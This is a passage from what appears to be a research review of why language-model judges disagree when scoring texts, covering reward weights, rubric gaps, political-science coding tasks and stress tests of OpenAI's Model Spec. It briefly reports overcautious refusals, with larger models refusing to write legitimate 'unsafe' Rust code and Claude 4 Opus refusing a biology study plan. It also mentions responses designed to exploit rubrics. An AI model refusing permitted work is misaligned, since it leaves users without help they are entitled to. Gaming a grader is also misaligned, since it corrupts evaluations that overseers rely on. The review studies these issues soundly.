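Each d is 1 if the model found more of that attribute in A, −1 if it found more in B, and 0 if it had no consistent reading. Each w is the weight of an attribute, and b represents any general tendency to pick A. Suppose that report A says more about elections, report B says more about tariffs, and b is zero. A model with a weight of 2 for elections and 1 for tariffs has a weighted sum of 2 − 1 = 1, so it picks A as the riskier report 73% of the time. A model with the same readings but a weight of 1 for elections and 2 for tariffs has a sum of −1, so it picks A 27% of the time.

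Each model's fitted weights were stable. When Cao and colleagues estimated them separately on two halves of the data, the two sets of estimates had a correlation between 0.911 and 0.986 for every model, after adjusting for the halves' smaller size. The average correlation between different models was only 0.609. Random error does not explain the gap, because estimated weights correlated at 0.944 in simulations where all the models had identical true weights.

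To check whether the weights differed only because the models read the attributes differently, Cao and colleagues replaced each model's readings with the majority reading of all 19 models and fitted the weights again. The average correlation between models was then 0.575, and the new weights predicted the models' choices almost as well as before (82.0% compared with 82.2%). On these shared readings, Gemma-4-31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, while Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. Both models come from Google, so reward profiles can differ considerably between models from the same developer.

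The weights describe a language model's behaviour, not its internal computation. Many of the 87 attributes overlap. Depth, detail level and elaboration, for example, tend to go together, so the logistic model has to split their shared effect among them. A single set of weights also can't represent a language model that favours short answers to simple questions and detailed answers to hard ones.

Cao and colleagues also looked for disagreements that no visible difference in perception could explain. They examined cases in which two models both gave consistent readings of at least 20 attributes and agreed on all of them. The models still chose different winners in 14.5% of these cases, compared with 21.8% when they disagreed on at least one attribute. Different weights can't explain all of the 14.5%. The rate falls from 20.8% when only five shared readings are required to 7.5% when 40 are required,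 which suggests that attributes without a consistent reading account for some of it. Some may also be noise of the kind Yagubyan measured, since each model made its overall choice only once.

### Changing the weights without changing the readings

If a model assesses the qualities of responses well but weights those qualities badly, changing only the weights should improve its decisions. Cao and colleagues kept each model's assessments of the qualities and fitted new weights to the reference labels in each dataset, which came from people, AI models or benchmark answers. They used three quarters of the labelled pairs for fitting and the rest for testing. Average agreement with the reference labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 models improved.

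Much of this gain comes from RM-Bench, where agreement rose from 65% to 94%. In the pairs taken from that dataset, the correct choice was always a plain response and the rejected one was more elaborate and heavily formatted, so weights that penalized length and formatting could do very well. Without RM-Bench, the average gain was 3.99 percentage points. Agreement fell by 2.35 points on JudgeBench, which includes comparisons based on whether an answer is correct. Kimi-K3, the largest model, dropped from 93.5% to 80.5% there. Its original verdicts evidently depended on information that was lost in a weighted sum of its attribute readings.

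When only 256 labels per dataset were available, reweighting also did better than fine-tuning, which adjusts the model itself, for all four models that Cao and colleagues tested. With all the training labels, fine-tuning did better for three of the four. The researchers suggest that a small number of overall labels shows which response a model should prefer but not which of its readings or priorities to change.

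Fitted weights can also improve results by giving little weight to attributes that a model perceives poorly, so these gains do not prove that the original mistakes came from unsuitable priorities.

### How far a verdict follows from the criterion scores

In the main *JudgeProfile* experiment, the models chose a winner without a rubric. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) studied models that had a rubric with five criteria: correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. It used Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user queries. Each model compared two responses on every criterion and then gave an overall verdict, all on five-point scales.

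Their measure, schematic adherence, is the share of the variance in a model's overall verdicts that its own criterion scores explain. In the linear version,

verdict = β₀ + β₁(correctness) + β₂(completeness) + β₃(safety) + β₄(conciseness) + β₅(style) + error

R² = 1 − Σ(verdict − predicted verdict)² / Σ(verdict − average verdict)²

A second version adds squares and products of the scores, in case a model combines the criteria in a more complicated way. Feuer and colleagues used the higher R² of the two versions, but the extra terms explained only about two to four percentage points more of the variance.

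| Model | Verdict variance left unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that many models fail to apply the rubric as instructed, but their prompt makes this conclusion doubtful. They told the model to think, before its final verdict, about how to weight the criteria "for this particular task and knowledge domain". A model that did so might put correctness first for a mathematics question and style first for a poem. One set of weights for all 500 queries would then fit its verdicts badly, even though the model had followed its instructions.

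Some of the unexplained variance also arises because Feuer and colleagues recorded a tie whenever they could not extract a score from a model's answer. Without reasoning, this happened for about 13% to 17% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's scores, but for well under 1% of GPT-4o-mini's. *JudgeProfile* included what appears to be the same DeepSeek model among its 19, and the fitted weights predicted 82.4% of that model's choices, which was about average. Predicting a choice between two responses from 87 attributes is easier than explaining a five-point verdict from five scores, but the result still suggests that the model's choices were not mostly noise.

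Schematic adherence also doesn't show whether two models give the criteria the same weight. If one model's verdict always matched its correctness score and another's always matched its style score, both would have perfect adherence. The measure can show that a verdict follows from the criterion scores, but a researcher still has to compare the fitted weights to see whether the models differ.

### What different weights predict

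If different weights cause a disagreement, it should recur when the models run again. The model that gives more weight to elections should also score election-heavy reports relatively high, including reports it has never seen. A researcher can fit each model's weights on half of the reports, use them to predict which model will score each remaining report higher, and check the predictions. If the predictions do no better than chance, the weights do not explain the disagreement.

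The *JudgeProfile* results only partly meet this test. Each model's weights predicted about 82% of its choices on pairs left out of the fitting, but many of those pairs may have had an obvious winner that almost any sensible weights would predict. When Cao and colleagues kept a model's readings but replaced its weights with those of Qwen3.5-27B, the prediction rate fell only from 82.2% to 79.9%. Replacing the readings and keeping the weights reduced it to 73.9%. They warn that the two replacements differ in size, so the figures do not show which factor matters more. Still, using a model's own weights improved predictions only slightly overall. Cao and colleagues do not report how well the weights predict choices on pairs where two models disagree, which would be more relevant here.

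Other differences between models are also systematic. In *Evaluative Fingerprints*, Nasser (2026) had nine models apply a rubric to 120 items three times each. Agreement between models was close to zero (an alpha of 0.042), yet a classifier given only the rubric scores identified the model that produced them 77.1% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing. Nasser attributes this to each model having its own theory of quality, including how much it emphasizes each dimension. But a classifier could also recognize a model by its general leniency, which belongs to the rater component and can differ between models even if their weights are the same.

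Leniency can affect single criteria too. *Autorubric* (2026) compared 2,793 judgments by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on whether a research report met a particular criterion. The models disagreed 600 times, and in 75% of those cases Gemini marked the criterion as met and Claude marked it as unmet. Gemini seems to count a criterion as met on less evidence. Different priorities among the criteria can't explain this pattern, because each judgment covered only one criterion.

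A model may also favour responses from its own family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, estimated this preference at 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points for four families of open-weight models. They compared how different models judged responses from the same family, because a simpler measure mostly reflected which responses were better. Hiding which model wrote a response might not remove the effect, which was closely related to the probability the judging model assigned to the text.

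A researcher therefore has to check what the disagreement depends on. Leniency raises or lowers a model's scores generally, and family preference depends on which model wrote the text. Disagreement caused by different weights should appear when each text is stronger on a different quality, but not when one text is better on everything the models value.

### When the rubric leaves the weights open

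A rubric can be ill-defined even when there is evidence that the models using it have different reward profiles. If a rubric counts both elections and tariffs as political risk but has no rule for comparing them, it is ill-defined, because careful human coders could defend either ranking. The models' profiles explain which report each one scores higher, but both scores are acceptable under the instructions because the rubric lacks that rule.

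Now suppose that the rubric assigns three points to a disputed election and one point to a new tariff. A model that recognizes both and still gives the tariff more points has misapplied the rubric. The same reward profile was a legitimate reading of the first rubric, which left the weights open. Reward profiles can therefore affect scores most when a rubric does not set the weights, and finding one is a reason to check whether the rubric sets them.

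Both main studies left the weighting to the models. Cao and colleagues asked for an overall choice without a rubric, and Feuer and colleagues told the models to choose weights for each task. The models could therefore have very different priorities without breaking any instruction. In a similar result for safety ratings, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that models were reasonably consistent with themselves but agreed particularly poorly about cultural sensitivity. It suggests that such criteria may be inherently underspecified.

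Naming the criteria that matter is a natural remedy, which Cao and colleagues tried with four models. For each model and dataset, they wrote a rubric from the six attributes with the largest weights in the fit to the reference labels. They compared the results with those from reweighting the same six attributes directly. They also measured how closely the weights inferred from a model's choices matched those fitted to the reference labels, on a scale where 100 means the same relative weights.

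| Model | Agreement, no rubric | Agreement, six criteria named | Agreement, six attributes reweighted | Weight match, before and after naming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8% | 66.8% | 68.6% | 58.9 → 54.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7% | 68.1% | 70.9% | 60.5 → 74.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8% | 73.3% | 73.3% | 51.2 → 71.5 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.9% | 68.1% | 70.7% | 69.9 → 71.9 |

Naming the criteria improved every model's decisions, but less than reweighting did for three of the four. For Qwen3.5-4B, the weights moved further from the target even as its decisions improved. Cao and colleagues conclude that rubrics do not directly control the weights, though the table shows that naming criteria shifted them considerably for the two larger Qwen models. The measure of the weights is hard to interpret, because reweighting six attributes, which sets the weights directly, scored only 57 to 60 on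 it. The rubric may also have changed how the models read the responses. The models' original attribute readings predicted their choices less well once they had a rubric, but Cao and colleagues did not repeat the attribute questions to find out why.

This result fits the argument about open rubrics, since a list of six criteria still leaves the model to resolve conflicts between them. But it does not show that stating weights in the rubric would make models agree more, because the models may not have received the same six criteria, and the experiment measured their agreement with reference labels, not with one another. A direct test would give several models the same criteria and items, first without weights and then with them.

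Researchers can also have the models score each criterion separately, then calculate the total themselves using fixed weights. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) describes several ways to set these weights, including weighting all criteria equally, having experts set the weights, and comparing criteria two at a time to establish which is more important. If the weights are the same for every model, any remaining disagreement must come from the criterion scores.

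That remainder could be large. The two models in *Autorubric* had a kappa of only 0.53 on single criteria, before any weighting. A more carefully written rubric may not reduce it. In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) refined rubrics so that responses designed to exploit them received high scores in 36.0% of cases instead of 46.4%. Alpha between the models hardly changed, from 0.531 to 0.519. The refinement aimed to make the rubrics harder to exploit without losing reliability, so it did not test whether settling the weights would raise agreement. It does show that a rubric can change what models reward without making them agree more.

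## Rubrics that leave the answer open

A rubric that doesn't specify how to weigh elections against tariffs is ill-defined. Rubrics can also be ill-defined because they leave the boundary of a category unspecified, require one label for a text that fits several, describe a construct so loosely that raters measure a related one instead, or contain contradictory rules.

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) compare statutes with the written principles that developers use to train language models. They distinguish ambiguity in how a rule is written from ambiguity that arises when someone applies it. A rule to "minimize harm" is ambiguous as written, because harm may mean only physical injury or may include damage to feelings and reputation. Even a well-drafted rule can prove ambiguous in a case its drafters did not foresee.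 To deal with both problems, courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague to guide behaviour, and a hierarchy of laws settles which of two conflicting rules prevails. A rubric has such safeguards only if the people who write it include them.

He and colleagues measure a rule's ambiguity by how much verdicts vary across a panel of models treated as "reasonable interpreters". This assumes that the models are reasonable and that the variation comes from the rule. A researcher whose models disagree still has to establish both.

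### A boundary the rubric does not draw

On an earnings call in November 2024, managers of the American electronics retailer Best Buy discussed how import tariffs might affect the company. Boustanifar and Mansouri had seven models score the call for political risk from 0 to 1. OpenAI's model gave it 0.75, citing the managers' remarks that "tariffs are very complex" and that higher prices don't help. Alibaba's Qwen model gave it 0.00, on the grounds that the discussion of tariffs did not indicate any significant political risk. The other five scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.70.

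Neither model overlooked the passage, so Boustanifar and Mansouri conclude that the two applied different implicit definitions of political risk. Their prompt makes this doubtful. It lists tariffs as an example of an explicit reference to political risk and reserves 0.00 for texts without any such reference, so a zero is hard to defend under those instructions. Qwen was also one of the two models that scored almost every call 0.00, so its score for Best Buy probably reflects that general tendency rather than its reading of this call.

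The prompt asks for the "presence and salience" of political risk but defines only the ends of the scale, with 0 as no mention and 1 as a major, explicit concern. A model that goes by how much of the call concerned tariffs might give 0.20, while one that goes by how serious the managers made them sound might give 0.75. Both scores would be defensible. A rule that 0.5 means "managers name a political force and describe its effect on costs or sales" would narrow the range. The size of a disagreement does not reveal its cause. For this call, a dispute between 0.00 and 0.20 would arise because 0.00 violates the prompt's definition of 0, while the much wider dispute between 0.20 and 0.75 would arise because the prompt doesn't define the scores between 0 and 1.

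Models can also disagree when the definition is precise. Boustanifar and Mansouri also asked the models to count expressions in seven categories, such as people's names, dates and sums of money, and to divide the count by the number of words in the text. Of the thirteen measures, this one had the lowest average rank correlation between models, at 0.23. The median count of expressions ranged from 12 for OpenAI's model to 100 for Google's. The models' word counts ranged from about a tenth of the true count to more than twice it. When they used the true word count instead, the average correlation rose to 0.47.

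Much of this disagreement came from bad arithmetic, so the remedy is a program that counts words rather than a better definition. But the rule, which counts a name as one unit however many words it contains, also seems unclear about whether a company mentioned ten times counts once or ten times. Different readings could explain some of the difference between 12 and 100.

### Texts that make more than one argument

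In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) had four models sort 1,260 public comments on a proposed US federal rule about the foods that shops must stock if they accept SNAP benefits, the government's food aid for people on low incomes. The models first described each comment's main argument in a word or two of their own, under five wordings of the prompt. They then chose from 17 categories that nutrition researchers had drawn up for the same comments, and repeated this ten times.

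Najera and colleagues took each model's most frequent answer as its vote and sorted the comments into four types.

| Type | How the four models voted | Own labels | 17 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | All chose the same theme | 1.4% | 29.9% |
| Binary theme split | Two themes | 13.9% | 49.0% |
| Deep theme disagreement | Three or four themes | 78.3% | 12.4% |
| Stance disagreement | Split on whether the comment supports the rule | 6.3% | 8.7% |

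They conclude that the rubric suppressed deep disagreement without resolving it. However, the 78.3% figure overstates how deep the disagreement was. For one comment, the labels counted as different themes included "Reduced Access", "Access Exception" and "Food Access". A fixed list of categories usefully removes such differences in vocabulary.

The disagreement that remained under the rubric is more informative. Given its 17 categories, the models still split over the theme of 61.4% of the comments. Each vote summarizes ten runs, so noise is unlikely to explain most of these splits. For example, a convenience store worker wrote that the shop already stocked more fresh food than before, that it also served customers who did not use SNAP, and that having to display a set number of units would leave perishable food to spoil. The models voted for at least three different categories on this comment.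 "Perishability" clearly fits, and "Cost-Benefit Argument", which includes claims that the rule would raise stores' costs, arguably does too.

When a comment matches several categories, the model must choose the "PRIMARY or most emphasized" point, but the prompt does not specify whether that means the first, the longest or the most forceful. The categories also overlap. A supporter's argument might belong under "Food access", "Access to Healthy Food", "Nutrition", "Health" or a category for the link between nutrition and health. The models split two ways on a short comment that called for more fresh fruit and vegetables in shops that accept SNAP, especially in areas with few places to buy them. The comment appears to match both access categories. The prompt also refers to 20 definitions but lists only 17, and it allows a stance, "facilitators to implementation", that appears in none of the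 17.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from models applying the rubric badly. When Najera and colleagues compared the themes the models assigned to 150 comments with their own labels, agreement ranged from 41% for Mistral-Medium to 70% for Gemini-3.1-pro. But those labels are one reading of the comments, made with the same overlapping categories, so some of the apparent errors may be defensible choices.

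One person also labelled 40 of the comments in their own words before seeing the models' labels, and changed 21 of the 40 afterwards. Twelve of the 21 new labels resembled one that a model had proposed at the start. Seeing other labels did not always increase agreement; the comment about fresh fruit and vegetables went from two distinct labels to four. One annotator is too few to estimate how often people would disagree over the 17 categories, but these changes suggest that many of the original labels were not the only reasonable ones.

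The simplest fix for a comment like the convenience store worker's is to let raters record every category that applies. Two raters who both list "Perishability" and "Cost-Benefit Argument" then agree, even if they would have chosen different categories when allowed only one. This would help less with the access categories, which need definitions that don't overlap.

### A question that replaces the construct

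Camuffo and colleagues warn that a model given a vague construct can measure a surrogate instead, such as how fluent or promotional a text is. To demonstrate this, they returned to their pair of clothing businesses and collected 20 answers to each of three questions, asked from an investor's viewpoint: which was more likely to succeed, which was a better idea, and which was better written.

The questions about success and about the better idea gave almost the same result, differing by 0.3 percentage points. The question about the writing shifted the choice by 12.7 points from the success question and 12.3 points from the idea question. Camuffo and colleagues call a shift of this size on identical texts a sign of construct failure.

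The experiment does not support that conclusion well. A careful person might also think that the business with less commercial promise had the better-written description. If the model had judged success only by the prose, its answers to all three questions should have matched. The near-identical answers about success and ideas are also hard to interpret, because the model may treat the two constructs as one, or the same business may be stronger on both. A better test would give sound businesses clumsy descriptions and poor businesses polished ones, then check which the model picks when asked about success. Camuffo and colleagues also changed only the wording, so they did not show two models choosing different surrogates.

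In another of their experiments, the question was always which business was "more likely to succeed", but the prompts assigned different viewpoints. Answers from the viewpoint of an environmental activist differed by 69 percentage points from those of an investor and by 85 points from those of the company's founder. The investor's and founder's answers differed by 16 points. The question did not define success, which could mean making a profit or reducing the harm done by the clothing industry. Because the viewpoints were assigned, the figures do not measure how far models differ when each has to supply its own. They do show how much an answer can depend on a standard that the question leaves out.

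### Principles that conflict

Rules can each be clear and still conflict. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, a long document of principles and rules for its models, and calls it a "formal framework for model behavior" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). The spec serves as a rubric when someone uses it to judge whether a response complies.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, searched for requests that force the principles in a model spec to compete. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations. Three models then wrote requests in which the two values of a pair conflicted. One request, which set task adherence against business optimization, asked for a paragraph telling a company's board that moving to the cloud would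 definitely cut IT costs by 50%, with no caveats. Zhang and colleagues also produced versions of each request that leaned strongly towards one value, to make them harder to answer. They generated more than 410,000 scenarios and based most of their analysis on about 300,000 that were sufficiently distinct.

Twelve models responded to each request: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. For each value, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible responses, from 0 for one that strongly opposed the value to 6 for one that strongly favoured it. Zhang and colleagues used this scale to score the responses and defined the disagreement among a set of models as

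D = max[SD(scores for value 1), SD(scores for value 2)]

where SD is the standard deviation. Suppose that five models score 1, 1, 4, 4 and 5 on task adherence and 3, 3, 3, 3 and 2 on business optimization. The standard deviations are 1.67 and 0.40, so D is 1.67. Zhang and colleagues counted a D of 1.5 or more as high disagreement. To reach that level, at least two models must be three points apart, which is the distance from neutral to either end of the scale. At least two models disagreed significantly in more than 220,000 of the scenarios, and most of the models diverged in more than 70,000.

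Disagreement among all twelve models is weak evidence about OpenAI's specification, since seven of them come from other developers. Zhang and colleagues therefore checked whether the five OpenAI models complied with the April 2025 version. Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each received the whole specification, the request and one response, and classified the response as compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. A response failed if at least two of the three did not classify it as compliant. The table gives the results for 1,000 scenarios of each kind.

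| | Random scenarios | High disagreement among all twelve models | High disagreement among the five OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five responses pass | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| At least one fails | 23.9% | 60.7% | 82.1% |
| All five fail | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues found that all five OpenAI models failed to comply with the specification in 9.7% of the scenarios where the models disagreed most, and in 0.7% of those where they disagreed least. They argue that these joint failures reveal faults in the specification. Five very different responses should include at least one that complies, so if all of them fail, there may be no way to comply. For example, some requests were for information that could be dangerous but also had legitimate research uses. Helping would break the safety rules, and refusing would break the principle of assuming the best intentions.

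In another scenario, about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, one response stressed fairness and another stressed the market. The evaluators found that both broke the principle of taking an objective point of view. Zhang and colleagues point out that such a question may have no neutral position.

### Whether harder scenarios explain the result

Joint failures may also have risen because the requests were harder. A difficult request can make models both disagree and fail, even when the specification is clear. Zhang and colleagues set out to write difficult requests, and their figures fit this explanation fairly well. Joint failures were 4.6 times as common in scenarios that divided the OpenAI models as in random ones, but scenarios with at least one failure were also 3.4 times as common. Among scenarios where at least one model failed, the share in which all five failed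 rose only from 4.6% to 6.2%, a difference small enough to be chance. Most of the increase in joint failures therefore came with a general increase in failures, which both explanations predict. Telling them apart would require scenarios of equal difficulty, some with conflicting principles and some without.

Even in the most disputed group, at least one OpenAI model passed in about 90% of the scenarios. If the evaluators were right, a compliant response existed in those cases and the models that failed did not produce one. High disagreement makes a contradiction in the specification much more likely, but it does not reliably show that a particular scenario contains one.

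Zhang and colleagues also treat it as a fault in the specification when the responses differ widely and all of them pass. For instance, all five OpenAI models declined to explain how to build a gun from household items, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. They think the specification lacks the detail needed to rank the more helpful refusals above the others. That may be so, but guidance on behaviour can reasonably permit several responses. A labelling rubric has less room for this, because the researcher needs one value for each text. And if unanimous failure and unanimous approval both count as faults, the specification could be judged free of fault only when some responses pass and others fail.

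Some of the disagreements had causes other than ambiguous principles. Claude 4 Opus refused to outline a study plan for synthetic biology, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a separate safety filter. Several larger models refused to write "unsafe" code in the programming language Rust, while smaller models complied. In Rust, the word names a standard, legitimate feature.

Models also decide what counts as compliance. All five responses failed in 9.7% of the most disputed scenarios when the three evaluators decided by majority vote, and in 49.4% when one evaluator's objection was enough to fail a response. So the estimate of how often the specification leaves no acceptable response depends heavily on how the evaluators' verdicts are combined.

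The evaluators' own disagreement is more direct evidence of a gap, because they applied one rubric to the same items. Their Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was only 0.42 over 5,000 responses. They differed partly in leniency, with Claude 4 Sonnet flagging 48.1% of the responses, Gemini 36.5% and o3 35.5%. But a difference in leniency alone would not explain why o3 flagged so many responses that Claude did not. Claude and o3 agreed on only 67.5% of the responses, which, together with their flagging rates, implies that o3 flagged about 10% of the responses where Claude did not, and Claude flagged about 22.5% where o3 did not.

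Three of the disputes show what the evaluators disagreed about:

- A parent wanted a science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. Claude objected that the omissions made it inaccurate. o3 accepted it because it contained no false statements.
- A model gave a simplified example of how banks assess loans. o3 objected that the response lacked a disclaimer about financial advice, which Claude did not consider necessary.
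- A user wanted a great-grandmother's account of the Holocaust rewritten in slang and emojis, and the model declined. Gemini accepted this as polite pushback in the user's interest. Claude objected that users may have their own material transformed.

Each dispute is about a question that whoever wrote the specification could answer, such as whether accuracy covers omissions. Zhang and colleagues report that most of the disagreements they checked came from different interpretations rather than oversights. This finding is based on their own reading of the cases, and an independent panel of people applying the same specification would provide stronger evidence.

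OpenAI has since revised the specification. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), the August 18, 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and how they should interact with teenagers, removed guidance written for older models, and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. The listed changes do not address the conflict between assuming good intentions and preventing harm. The failure rates apply to the 2025 version and the models of that time, not necessarily to the current document.

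### Why some criteria do better than others

A rubric can be clear on one criterion and vague on the next. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* reports an experiment in which six models answered six yes-or-no questions about English responses written by GPT-4o-mini. Of these responses, 56 were to requests about violence and other obvious harms, and 300 were to requests for regulated advice, such as financial advice, or for automated decisions about people. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha among the six models.

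| Criterion | Violence and other obvious harms | Regulated advice and automated decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Helpfulness | 0.78 | 0.19 |
| Safety | 0.60 | −0.04 |
| Warnings | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Explanation | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Cultural sensitivity | 0.03 | 0.19 |

You can usually tell from a response's wording whether it refuses a request, so it makes sense that models agree about refusal. Alpha for refusal is lower in the second column mainly because refusals were rare there. The models still gave the same answer 99.8% of the time. Rarity does not explain the result for cultural sensitivity in the first column, where raw agreement was only 54%.

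The question on cultural sensitivity was whether the response took account of cultural cues in the request. But GPT-4o-mini mostly met the harmful requests with refusals or standard disclaimers, and the rubric had no "not applicable" option. Each rater had to decide whether a refusal that ignores culture is insensitive or merely brief. The researchers also read a sample of Gemini-2.5-Flash's judgments on the advice requests in English and Hindi, and found that the criterion it applied for cultural sensitivity varied from the mere presence of cultural cues to signs of discrimination or stereotyping.

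A question that the rubric leaves open can affect models differently. When the six models judged translations of the same responses to harmful requests, Llama-3.3-70B's judgments of cultural sensitivity were consistent across languages, with an alpha of 0.80, while Gemma-3-27B's alpha was 0.02. Llama seems to have applied one reading throughout, and Gemma did not apply any reading consistently. Repeating the task would therefore not reliably reveal a gap in a rubric, because a gap can produce either stable or unstable labels.

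The results for safety show that a definition may work for some texts and fail for others. All the models answered the same question in both columns, but alpha fell from 0.60 to −0.04. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged most of the responses in the second column unsafe, explaining that a model should not give such advice in regulated fields, while the other models mostly judged them safe. The rubric left open whether giving financial advice is unsafe in itself, a question that rarely arises for requests about violence. A single agreement score for the whole rubric would have hidden this problem.

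### Ambiguous items and ambiguous rubrics

Disagreement may come from the text even when the rubric is clear. If a manager says only that "conditions abroad are difficult", this could refer to tariffs, a war or weak demand, and defining political risk more precisely won't settle which. If the manager says instead that tariffs will raise prices, the text is clear, and a disagreement over whether to score it 0.20 or 0.75 is about the scale. One way to tell the cases apart is to ask who could settle the disagreement. The text is ambiguous if only the speaker could, and the rubric is ambiguous if the researcher who wrote it could do so without learning anything more about the text.

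In some cases, both the text and the rubric are unclear. The convenience store worker could say which objection mattered most, and the researchers could allow more than one label. A rubric can also include a rule for unclear texts, such as labeling them "unclear", so that raters agree on the label even when nobody knows what the writer meant.

Boustanifar and Mansouri found that disagreement between the models did not predict disagreement among analysts and investors. This is some evidence against ambiguity in what the companies said, but not against ambiguity in the rubrics, because analysts who forecast a company's earnings never have to decide what counts as political risk or how much of it deserves a 0.5.

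If a gap in the rubric causes the disagreement, the disputed items should cluster around an identifiable boundary, such as passing mentions of tariffs or advice without a disclaimer, and the models should mostly agree on items far from it. Because a researcher can easily invent a boundary after seeing the disputes, they should describe it using half of the items and then check whether the description predicts the disputes in the other half. General features of a text are a poor substitute for this description. In the earnings calls, features such as company size, readability and the share of forward-looking language, together with the choice of measure, industry and quarter, explained only about 20% of the variation in how much the models disagreed. None of those features records whether a manager mentioned tariffs without describing their effect.

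Careful people who have only the written rubric should split at the same boundary, and each side should be able to point to wording that supports its label. A quirk of one model would not divide people this way. If several trained readers scored the Best Buy call and their scores ranged from 0.2 to 0.8, the zeros would be errors, but the spread would show that the scale still needed better definitions.

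## Do models disagree where people disagree?

A researcher can test whether careful people disagree on the same items as the models by having several people label a sample of the items independently, using the same rubric. If the people agree on a label and the models don't, the models are the more likely cause of the disagreement.

| | Models agree | Models split |
|---|---|---|
| People agree | The rubric probably settles the item. | The models probably misread the text or misapply the rubric. |
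| People split | The models may share a habit that fills a gap in the rubric, or one of the people may have made a mistake. | The text or the rubric is probably ambiguous. |

These inferences can fail for a single item. People and models may both split on a long text because some of each overlooked a decisive sentence near the end, even though the rubric is clear. People may also agree despite a gap in the rubric because their shared background leads them to fill it the same way.

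A small panel of people can miss a real split, too. Suppose half of all careful readers would label a text yes and half no. Three of them will still all agree a quarter of the time. If only a fifth of readers would dissent from the majority, three readers will all agree 52% of the time (0.8³ + 0.2³). The test is therefore more informative across many items than on a single one.

### Fourteen tasks from political science

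The largest such comparison is in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, by Kentaro Nakamura, Jing Ling Tan and George Yean. They took one yes-or-no question from each of 14 published studies, such as whether a campaign message attacks the opponent or whether a speech in parliament uses emotive rhetoric. For each question, they drew 100 texts at random from the original collection. Thirteen models, ranging from Mistral 7B (May 2024) to GPT-5.5 (April 2026), labelled all 1,400 texts.

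The three authors labelled the same texts as the models, using the same codebooks. They did not practise on sample texts or discuss hard cases, because that would have given them information the models lacked. Their agreement ranged from an alpha of 0.87 for attacks on an opponent to −0.02 for emotive rhetoric. They therefore divided the tasks into seven with an alpha above 0.4 and seven below.

To measure how much the models disagreed about a text, Nakamura and colleagues used

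disagreement = 2p(1 − p)

where p is the share of the 13 models that answer yes. This is the probability that two models drawn at random give different labels, if the same model can come up twice. It is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they divide evenly. One dissenter among 13 gives 0.14, and two give 0.26.

| | Texts on which the three people agreed | Texts that split them |
|---|---|---|
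| Seven more reliable tasks | 0.075 (565 texts) | 0.250 (135 texts) |
| Seven less reliable tasks | 0.085 (440 texts) | 0.239 (260 texts) |

In both groups of tasks, model disagreement was about three times as high on texts where people disagreed as on texts where they agreed. The 95% interval for the increase was 0.12 to 0.23 in the more reliable tasks and 0.09 to 0.22 in the others.

The models also agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. In the more reliable tasks, the average alpha among people was 0.61, and every model except Mistral 7B scored 0.47 to 0.64 with them. In the less reliable tasks, the average among people fell to 0.28, and the same models scored 0.29 to 0.44.

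When the three coders split two to one on a text, a model sided with the majority about two thirds of the time. Nakamura and colleagues describe this figure as a model's agreement with one coder on texts that divide the other two. The two descriptions are equivalent because, with only two possible labels, the remaining coder is always in the majority. A model that picked labels at random would have sided with the majority half the time, so the choice of label on these texts was not entirely arbitrary.

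Much of the models' disagreement, however, was on texts that people labeled the same way. When the averages in the table are weighted by the number of texts, the 28% of texts on which people disagreed account for about 55% of the disagreement between models. In the more reliable tasks, such texts account for only about 44%, so most of the models' disagreement was on texts that all three people labeled the same way. A larger panel would have disagreed on some of these texts, but others probably belong in the cell of the first table where disagreement suggests a problem with the models.

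### Whether other people split in the same places

The authors served as coders, which is a weakness because they knew what they expected to find. They were also not specialists in most of the 14 subjects, and they had rebuilt the codebooks from the published articles with help from GPT-5.5. They think a trained coding team would have agreed more often.

They addressed these concerns in two ways. First, they recruited five researchers with doctorates in political science to label texts from two of the tasks, one on climate security and one on World Bank loan conditions. For each task, the specialists labelled the ten texts on which the models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least. Pairs of specialists gave the same label 93% of the time on the first set and 60% on the second. Choosing between two labels at random would produce 50% agreement, so expertise did little to help the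 specialists agree on the texts that divided the models. However, the comparison covers only 40 texts and leaves out those on which the models disagreed moderately.

Second, the researchers repeated the main test on three other studies whose original coding instructions were available. Two of these had labels from several original coders, who were not involved in the new study. For a question about nostalgia in political texts, disagreement between models was 0.163 where the original coders agreed and 0.304 where they did not. In the other study, the figures were 0.276 and 0.364, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). The result therefore doesn't depend entirely on the researchers' own labels or reconstructed codebooks.

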